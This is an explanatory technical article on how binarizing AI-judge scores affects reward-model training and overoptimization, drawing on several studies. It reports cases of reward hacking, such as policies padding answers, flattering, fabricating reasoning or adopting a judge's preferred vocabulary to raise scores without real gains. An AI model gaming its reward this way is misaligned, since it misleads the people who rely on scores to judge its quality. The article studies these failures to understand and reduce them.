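# Binary Versus Graded Reward Signals and the Overoptimization of AI Judges

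## How judge scores become training signals, and how overoptimization is measured

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In the later stages, called post-training, they sample responses from the model, score them, and adjust the model to produce high-scoring kinds of response more often. Human raters can do the scoring, but they are slow and expensive, so a second model now does much of it.

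The judge model makes mistakes, and may give high scores to long or confident answers whether or not they are right. If the model in training happens to give an answer that the judge scores too highly, further training on that reward reinforces the behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking. Overoptimization is the stage of training when the judge's score still rises but the true quality of the responses stalls or falls.

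Many training pipelines binarize the judge's scores before using them, keeping only which of two responses is better or whether a response passes or fails. This removes some real information about quality and some of the judge's error, so it is not obvious in advance whether the trained model will exploit the judge more or less, and theory and experiments give conflicting answers.

### One score, several signals

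The two main kinds of judge are reward models and prompted judges. A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives grading instructions in plain words. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses typical instructions. One prompt lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as criteria, and the judge returns an integer from 0 to 100. Another presents two responses to the same question, and the judge answers A, B or a tie. A graded score is a judge's output on any scale with more than two values.

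Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases, and a judge that scores from 0 to 10 gives response A a 7 and response B a 5. The table uses invented numbers to show four kinds of training signal for response A.

| Form of the signal | What training receives for response A |
|---|---|
| Graded reward | 7 |
| Preference pair with response B | "A beats B" |
| Pass/fail reward with a cutoff of 6 | 1 (pass) |
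| Rubric: Sun lights half the Moon (weight 3, met); viewing angle changes (weight 3, met); phases named in order (weight 2, not met) | 6/8 = 0.75 |

A flawless response that scored 10 would also get a pass/fail reward of 1, and the preference pair would be the same if B had scored 0.

Binarizing happens at three points: when developers label preference pairs, when they reward sampled responses, and when a judge scores single criteria. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, details how pairs are labelled. A pool of 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, wrote the responses. A large judge then rated them from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each aspect, the developers weighted all five possible ratings by the probability the judge gave to each, rather than taking the most likely one,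 so a response could score 3.7 as well as 4. They then averaged the results over the four aspects. The highest-scoring response to a prompt became "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected", and the training loss used only that ordering.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the score margin, the difference between the judge's scores for the two responses, to filter helpfulness pairs. The developers also pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, but they keep a helpfulness pair only if the top score is above 6 and the margin is at least 2. A pair that barely meets the margin threshold gets the same label as one with a much wider margin.

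In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and receives a reward for each. For programming tasks, the Apertus developers gave a binary reward only when the code passed every test case. A program checked this, but a judge can fill the same role. In a side experiment on reasoning tasks, also with binary rewards, the team had a judge review every answer the checking program rejected. The judge could only change fails to passes, so if it was too lenient, wrong answers were rewarded.

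Rubrics move the binary decision down a level. A rubric lists criteria with weights $w_j$, and the judge returns a verdict $z_j$ of 1 or 0 on each. The response's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses scores of this kind, which combine binary verdicts on individual criteria into a total. It points out that these scores also yield a preference pair, in which the response with the higher total wins. The individual verdicts cannot be recovered from the pair. Although each verdict is binary, the total is graded, and with eight equally weighted criteria it can take nine values. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues for keeping this partial credit because its training method compares responses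 within a group, and the reward should differ whenever the responses differ in quality.

### From labels to a trained model

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores with choices. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

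The probability that A is preferred depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. If one point on the Moon judge's scale equals one unit of reward, A's two-point lead gives it a probability of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. A thresholded label is always A, while a sampled label is A with probability 0.88 and B with probability 0.12. Both are hard labels because they assign the winner a probability of 1, whereas a soft label would assign A a probability of 0.88.

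To train a reward model $r_\phi$ on hard labels, developers collect pairs with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Binary labels go in and a model with graded scores comes out. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, or policy, $\pi_\theta$, to raise those scores without straying too far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

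$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the original. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, taken over responses sampled from the current policy. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

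Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution, in which each response's old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss on the policy itself. With $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ as the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, the loss is

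$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the reward gap, the difference between the rewards that the policy implicitly assigns to the two responses. Each training step raises the winning response's probability and lowers the losing one's, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{reward gap})$. At the start of training, the policy equals its reference, so the gap is zero and every pair gets a weight of one half, whether the judge scored the two responses two points apart or a fifth of a point apart.

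Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no pairs. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses (64 in the original work), each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits the incentive to change any token's probability in a single update, and a KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from the reference model overall. If the Moon question yields four responses with scores of 8, 7, 5 and 4, their mean is 6 and their standard deviation is 1.58, so their advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. With a pass mark of 6, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become 1, 1, −1 and −1. The pass mark therefore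 raises the advantage of the response that scored 7 from 0.63 to 1, the same as that of the response that scored 8.

### The founding experiment

Detecting overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of responses, which is unknown in ordinary training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a synthetic setting in which a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters. They defined its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back 10% for validation, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. A smaller model's score is the proxy reward. They then optimized language models against a proxy while recording both rewards.

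They applied the pressure in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged: it writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning, here with an algorithm called PPO, changes the model's weights. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

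The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient above. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the loss that eventually outweighs it. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gold reward returns to its starting value. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the result at n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

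For best-of-n, those distances come from the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Best-of-16 gives $\ln 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.84$ nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although earlier work had assumed it was exact. For example, if a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, however large n becomes. The bound is tight when every response is improbable, which is usually true of long texts. They estimate that the error at n = 16 is under 0.005 nats if no response has a probability above 1 in 100,000.

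A pass/fail judge similarly limits how far best-of-n can shift a model's output distribution. If half of the model's responses pass and ties are broken at random, best-of-n can at most discard the failing half, which shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of no more than 0.69 nats. A graded judge sets no such limit, because there is nearly always a response with a slightly higher score.

The smooth curves in the experiment appear only in averages over many questions. On a single question, the gold reward can fluctuate as the number of samples grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy reward was a sponge, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and the gold reward recovered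 to 0.55.

As the proxy gained parameters, $\beta$ fell smoothly and the peak gold reward rose. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with proxy size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from slower deterioration in the gold reward. More data also helped, though less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but running through the same data four times did not improve the gold reward.

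The size of the language model being trained had little effect on overoptimization. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion because it started out performing better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization across methods. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping, in that it did not raise the gold reward achieved at a given KL divergence. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

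Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in gold reward mainly to the proxy scoring responses unlike any in its training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. They also considered a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, but under that account the gold reward would never decline. If both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy reward still selects for quality, only less efficiently. When the noise varies as much as quality does, half of each gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward.

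Overoptimization still occurs in models newer than those of 2022. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in reinforcement learning, in DPO and in selection among finished responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model against preference reward models. The reward rose while the model's score on a benchmark of counselling quality fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. Retraining the reward model on the exploits they had found did not prevent new ones.

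### The labels behind the curves

In the 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues thresholded the labels, marking the response with the higher gold reward as the winner of each pair, however small the difference. The standard overoptimization curves therefore already describe binarized data. They also tried sampled labels, and mention in a footnote that the results were noisier.

Thresholding removed the gold model's confidence from the labels, so the proxies' scores were on the wrong scale to be read as probabilities. After the experiments, the researchers corrected the scale used in the graphs by rescaling each proxy's scores to fit a validation set of soft labels. Rescaling does not change which of two responses scores higher, so it had no effect on best-of-n, and the researchers expected almost none on reinforcement learning.

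The experiment also binarized only the labels, and the language models then maximized a graded proxy reward. Its design ensured that the labels always identified the better response. In a pipeline like that of Apertus, a fallible judge produces the scores behind the labels, so the pairs contain its mistakes from the start.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n study with both kinds of binary label. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons. They derived a law in which the achievable gold reward grows with $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Under this law, more data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log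 M}$ by only about 40%. The law also implies that the useful KL divergence grows with $\log M$, and that going beyond it risks overoptimization.

When they replaced thresholded labels with sampled ones, 33.6% of the labels changed. On average, then, the gold model's scores favored one response in a pair by about two to one, but thresholding had recorded every preference as certain. The same law still fitted, though slightly less well. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 95.1% of the variance instead of 99.2%. The theory predicts this, since the noise in sampled labels averages out only with enough comparisons. However, a good fit describes the shape of the curve and doesn't show which labels make a judge easier to exploit. Both versions of the experiment also used binary labels, and no proxy was trained on the gold scores themselves.

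## What information a binary label keeps and what it loses

Thresholded and sampled labels both record only a winner, but they lose different information. Suppose a judge scores three responses to a prompt 9, 8.9 and 1. Thresholding labels the first response better than the other two, and the second better than the third. Scores of 9, 2 and 1 would give the same labels, so the labels alone don't show whether the second response was nearly as good as the first or nearly as bad as the third. Repeating the comparisons doesn't help, because a thresholded label is the same every time.

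A single sampled label is less reliable than a thresholded one, but how often the lower-scored response wins carries information about the scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with one point on the judge's scale equal to one unit of reward, a response scored 9 beats one scored 3 with probability $\sigma(6) \approx 0.998$, while a response scored 7.1 beats one scored 7.0 with probability $\sigma(0.1) \approx 0.525$. Thresholding gives both pairs the same label. With sampling, the lower-scored response wins about once in 400 labels in the first pair and nearly half the time in the second.

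Reading the margin from the upsets takes many labels. Near one half, a proportion estimated from $n$ labels has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so placing 0.525 two standard errors above one half requires

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.025}\right)^2 = 1{,}600$$

Those 1,600 labels estimate the margin of 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.05. Estimating the six-point margin equally precisely would take about 160,000 labels, because the weaker response so rarely wins. Sampled labels therefore measure small margins much more precisely than large ones.

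Real datasets rarely come near these numbers. They typically contain one comparison for each pair of responses, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. A reward model must then combine evidence from different pairs, and it can recover the scale only if it correctly identifies which pairs are similar.

### When noise reveals the scale

Noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this for an evaluator who compares sequences of actions. If the evaluator's choices follow Bradley-Terry probabilities and the data are unlimited, the comparisons determine the exact reward for everything that can happen in the environment. If the evaluator never errs, multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves every comparison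 unchanged. In some environments, so does any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero.

Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends on the exact form of the noise. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a version of Bradley-Terry in which a response of utility $u_1$ beats one of utility $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 then give a probability of 0.75, and so do utilities of 0.09 and 0.03. Even unlimited labels reveal only the ratio of the utilities, but training also needs their difference, which is 0.6 in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

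With human raters, nobody knows the right formula. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of fixing an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as equally large. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds that raters may not look closely, and may have default habits such as favouring one kind of answer. It writes the log-odds of a choice as

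$$\log\frac{q_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$, $v$ is the reward, $\beta_{ij}$ the attention paid to the pair and $\eta_{ij}$ the default. For any rewards whatever, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly, so collecting more labels of the same kind cannot settle which rewards are right.

These objections are weaker when developers draw labels from a judge's scores, because the developers chose the formula. But the scale they can recover is the judge's, including its mistakes.

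A binary label computed from two scores cannot contain more information about the judge's opinion than the scores did, but a label from a comparison made separately can. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments in which 100 people per task either scored items or compared them. It explains the results by proposing that people do not compare two things by scoring each and checking which number is higher. A language model prompted to choose between A and B may also choose differently than its separate scores imply.

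Some information can be lost before a label is assigned, when developers keep only a prompted judge's most likely score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared this practice with averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability, as the Apertus developers did. The average gave more accurate judgments in 92 of 120 cases.

### Finer labels with the same average

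Human annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models recorded four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". The developers merged the top two levels and discarded the rest. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* to motivate a theory of what information coarse labels lose.

In their theory, a label $Z$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a labelling scheme is a list of permitted values, such as 0 and 1, or 0, 0.5 and 1. The theory rests on a single assumption, that labels are unbiased:

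$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

Liu and colleagues assume that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the first response. If that share is 80%, a binary label must equal 1 in 80% of cases. A three-level label can equal 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which also averages 0.8. They call this assumption "wisdom of the crowd", after a 1907 report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. To bring human labels closer to the assumption, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response.

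The usual training loss for a predicted probability $h$ is

$$\ell(Z,h) = -Z\log h - (1-Z)\log(1-h)$$

The loss uses the label $Z$ only as a multiplier, so averaging the loss over many labels is equivalent to replacing $Z$ with its mean, which is 0.8 under both schemes in the example. Any given reward model therefore has the same expected loss, known as the population loss, under every unbiased scheme, and with unlimited data the same model is best under all of them. Finer labels can help only when the dataset is finite.

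To find that advantage, Liu and colleagues introduce hierarchical expectation. A fine label is a hierarchical expectation of a coarse one if an extra random draw whose average is the fine label would produce the coarse label. For instance, flipping a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.8 turns a soft label of 0.8 into a hard label. The coarse label is then the fine label plus noise.

They measure the harm from this noise with Rademacher complexity, which describes how easily a family of models can fit accidents in the data. It attaches a random sign $\varepsilon_i$, plus or minus one, to each of the $n$ training examples and finds the model $h$ whose losses line up best with the signs:

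$$\text{Rad} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{h} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\, \ell(Z_i, h)\right]$$

For any one model, the sum is linear in the labels. The maximum of linear functions is convex, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Replacing coin-flip labels with their averages can therefore lower the Rademacher complexity, $\text{Rad}$, but never raise it. By a standard result, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most $2\,\text{Rad} + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$. Finer labels can tighten this bound, for DPO as well as for reward models. The bound is only an upper limit, so it can't be used to predict how much better a judge will be in practice.

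Liu and colleagues ran an experiment on a public dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, using a reward model with 27 billion parameters as the oracle for the "true" preference probabilities. The model's raw score margins were so wide that most of these probabilities were close to 1, so they divided the margins by 20/3 to make the spread more realistic. They then trained two small reward models, based on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, on four kinds of label. The table shows how often each picked the better response, averaged over five runs, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

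| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Binary, sampled | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

The choice of label hardly mattered on familiar data, but on RewardBench sampled binary labels lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Adding a single middle level recovered most of that loss. This suggests that the choice of label could affect overoptimization, because Gao and colleagues traced the decline in gold reward mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. But RewardBench consists of fixed pairs, and nobody optimized a language model against these judges, so the experiment measures how accurate the judges are, not how easily a model could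 exploit them.

### Where the theorem stops

The binary labels in that comparison were sampled from the oracle probability, and thresholding breaks the theorem's only assumption by removing that sampling. For a pair with a preference probability of 0.525, the thresholded label is always 1, so its average is 1 rather than 0.525 and the training loss has a different target. Thresholding avoids sampling noise, which averages out over many labels, but adds a bias that remains however much data developers collect. The theorem therefore does not cover pipelines like those of Apertus and LLM-jp-4, which always mark the higher-scoring response as the winner.

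A second experiment by Liu and colleagues, designed to study ties, gives an idea of the damage. They fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share labelled as ties (0.5). The oracle always favoured the dataset's chosen response, so every untied label marked the higher-scoring response as better and was in effect thresholded.

With no tied pairs, the two reward models still ranked 92.2% and 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but they were far too confident in their rankings. Measured against the oracle's probabilities, the loss was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, both worse than the 0.69 a model would get by always answering 50%. Labelling a quarter of the pairs as tied brought both losses below 0.69. In the first experiment, models trained on sampled binary labels had losses of about 0.57, almost the same as those trained on the oracle's probabilities.

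The two experiments used different amounts of data, and the untied pairs in the second were more often clear wins, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But the gap is large enough that thresholding probably caused most of the harm. Ties had much less effect on ranking. Gemma's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 93.6% to 95.3% with half the pairs tied, but accuracy on RewardBench showed no steady trend for either model. Training only on ties taught the models nothing, since a model can satisfy every such label by giving all responses the same reward.

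### How far order alone can take a policy

An overconfident judge can still select good responses, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the proxy's scores, not the size of the gaps between them. This is why Aouad and colleagues could prove their square-root law for the achievable gold reward with both thresholded and sampled labels.

Their model is a simple selection problem. A large pool of responses has independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $s$, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. A policy has $M$ comparisons to go on. It must choose a relevant response while keeping its KL divergence within $K$ of a base policy that ignores the rewards. Its average gain in gold reward over that base policy, $\Delta$, satisfies

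$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first half of the proof bounds the gain in terms of $K$. Very good responses are rare under a normal distribution, and making them common increases the KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues show that the gain is at most $K/t + ts^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2K}$.

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the top relevant response in the data, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$.

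This second limit depends on how many responses the data cover, and it would hold even if developers replaced every label with the exact gold rewards of both responses. Graded labels therefore cannot raise the limit in this model; only covering more responses can. A real reward model can also generalize from one text to a similar one, which this model rules out by assuming that rewards are independent.

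Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. They choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, or about 775 for 300,000 comparisons, and compare every pair once. Thresholded labels then give the complete ranking. With sampled labels, they rank responses by the share of comparisons each one wins, and wins by the worse response cancel out more as the number of opponents grows. The policy draws a random subset of roughly $e^K$ relevant responses and returns the highest-ranked. For large $K$ and $M$, its gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling for both kinds of label, although noisier labels weaken the guarantee for small datasets.

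With the fraction $p$ included, the useful KL divergence is about $\log(pM)$. If 1% of the pool is relevant to each prompt, 600 comparisons support about 1.8 nats (roughly best-of-15), and 300,000 support about 8 nats (roughly best-of-8,000). Nobody can measure $p$ directly, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a KL budget as data grows than for choosing the initial one.

Beyond that budget, the theory predicts that gold reward will plateau rather than fall, because its ideal proxy assigns each response its expected gold reward given the data. Proxy and gold reward therefore agree on average under any policy. A trained reward model is not guaranteed to have this property. Once optimization has used all the information in the labels, optimizing further may raise the proxy reward only by exploiting the model's errors.

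In their experiment, they increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs of responses. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy and thresholded labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in this peak, $\log M$ 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3% and $M$ 57.1%. The first two are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only doubles over the whole range, but for the larger proxies $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better.

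With sampled labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest proxy but worse for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy. The results also held under an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights responses by their proxy reward. Gold rewards were visibly skewed on the four prompts examined, so the law seems to hold even when rewards are not exactly normally distributed.

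### Trading one prompt against another

A ranking is enough to choose among responses to one prompt, but training adjusts a single set of weights for all prompts, so a change that improves results on one prompt can worsen them on another. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the loss on 27% of them ended up higher than at the start. To decide whether such a trade-off is worthwhile, we need to know how much each improvement matters.

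Provably, no algorithm can always choose the right model for a developer from thresholded labels, which record which response is better but not by how much. Suppose model A is better on a medical question and model B is better on a question of style. Two developers agree on which response is better for each question, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

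Zhao and colleagues quantify the possible loss. They treat training as a choice among strategies that a model already has, and compare it to an election with prompts as the voters and strategies as the candidates. For example, a careful strategy might earn 0.9 on each of three prompts, while a quick one earns 1 on two of them and 0 on the third. The quick strategy wins two comparisons out of three, although its average is only 0.67. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best achievable result can exceed what training delivers by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

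In an experiment on 50 reasoning questions, Zhao and colleagues gave an AI judge pairs of correct answers, where one answer in each pair included backtracking to check the work. The judge preferred the more direct answer in a large majority of cases, though backtracking may be the safer habit overall. The theory also suggests that a small number of graded scores is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor, and that this number grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

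To test the value of the scale, Whitfill and Slocum had a reward model score pairs of responses, then trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the sign of each score margin and another on the margin itself. Training on margins produced a 50% higher mean reward, and after 2,000 steps that model already scored higher than the other did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with wide margins. The two runs also used different loss functions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. More importantly, the reward model that supplied the labels also scored the results, which made its judgments correct by definition. The experiment therefore shows how much the scale helps when the judge has no errors to exploit.

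### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats lost information as a cause of reward hacking in its own right. Its Proxy Compression Hypothesis starts with the many features $z$ that people care about in a response, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. A judge compresses these features into one score, $e(x,y) = C(z; x, y)$, so very different responses can receive the same score. In the survey's example, a flawed judge rates a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. Programs that check only final answers also compress, since a lucky guess with invented reasoning scores the same as a sound derivation.

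Compression is the first of three forces in the hypothesis. The second is optimization, which favours whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. The third is mutual adaptation, in which developers repeatedly update the model and the judge against each other, which entrenches their shared blind spots. The evidence is argument and published cases, including padded answers, flattery and made-up reasoning. These cases fit the hypothesis but do not show that compression is the cause. Showing that would take an experiment that varied how coarse the signal is while keeping the judge and the optimization the same.

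Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, replies that compression by itself does not prove that hacking must occur, because a single number can preserve all the ranking information a task requires. For example, if a judge's score always equals the true reward plus a constant, best-of-n selects the same responses with either one. Wahi also describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on a judge's check of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The judge gave credit for the wrong thing, and a finer scale would not necessarily have fixed that.

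The hypothesis is mainly about how human goals are turned into the judge's score, and binarizing happens after that. A pass mark of 6 gives the same reward to a careful answer that scored 7 and a padded one that scored 9. This removes a reason to pad if the padded answer is no better, but it removes a reason to improve if the padded answer is better. Both cases count as compression, so we cannot predict from the hypothesis alone whether a binary signal will lead to more exploitation or less.

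## Why hard labels push the reward gap without limit

When training replaces a preference probability of 0.525 with a label of 1, the target moves from a small reward gap to an infinite one. Let $g$ be the reward gap between the labelled winner and the loser, and $p$ the target probability that the winner is better. With $\sigma(g)$ as the predicted probability, the usual training loss has the slope

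$$\ell'(g) = \sigma(g) - p$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, at $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gap is 0.1 for $p = 0.525$, about 2 for $p = 0.88$ and 6.9 for $p = 0.999$. When $p = 1$, the slope never reaches zero because $\sigma(g)$ is below 1 at every finite gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(g)$, which falls more and more slowly as the gap widens, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

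The reward gap on one pair can stay finite if labels on similar pairs conflict with that pair's label, since a reward model uses the same weights for all of them. Thresholded labels computed from one judge's scores never conflict. A reward model that reproduces the judge's scores agrees with every label, so doubling all its rewards lowers the loss, as does every later doubling. This is consistent with the extreme overconfidence that Liu and colleagues measured in reward models trained on thresholded labels. With sampled labels, the lower-scoring response sometimes wins, and very large rewards raise the loss on those pairs. However, a large model that sees each pair only once may memorize these exceptions.

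### Why the KL term does not help

In DPO, the reward gap is $\beta h$, where $h$ is the log-ratio gap:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

A gap of $h$ means that training has multiplied the winner's odds against the loser by $e^h$. The loss $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ keeps falling as $h$ grows, for every positive $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ achieves the same loss with a smaller shift in the odds, but the loss still has no minimum at any finite $h$.

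Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, starting from the objective that DPO is meant to solve. The optimal policy weights each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$. If one response always wins, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is infinite, even after dividing by $\beta$, so the loser's probability must be zero. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it is finite and the reward gap is not. For example, if the reference policy gives two responses a probability of one half each, moving all the probability to the winner adds only 0.69 nats of KL divergence.

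The reward gap can grow without limit even when people disagree about which response is better. In an example from Azar and colleagues, 80% of people prefer one response, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. With three comparisons, that response wins all three about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). When it does, the best fit to the data gives the other response a probability of zero. In a dataset with one comparison per pair, the best fit also gives a probability of zero to every losing response that appears only once.

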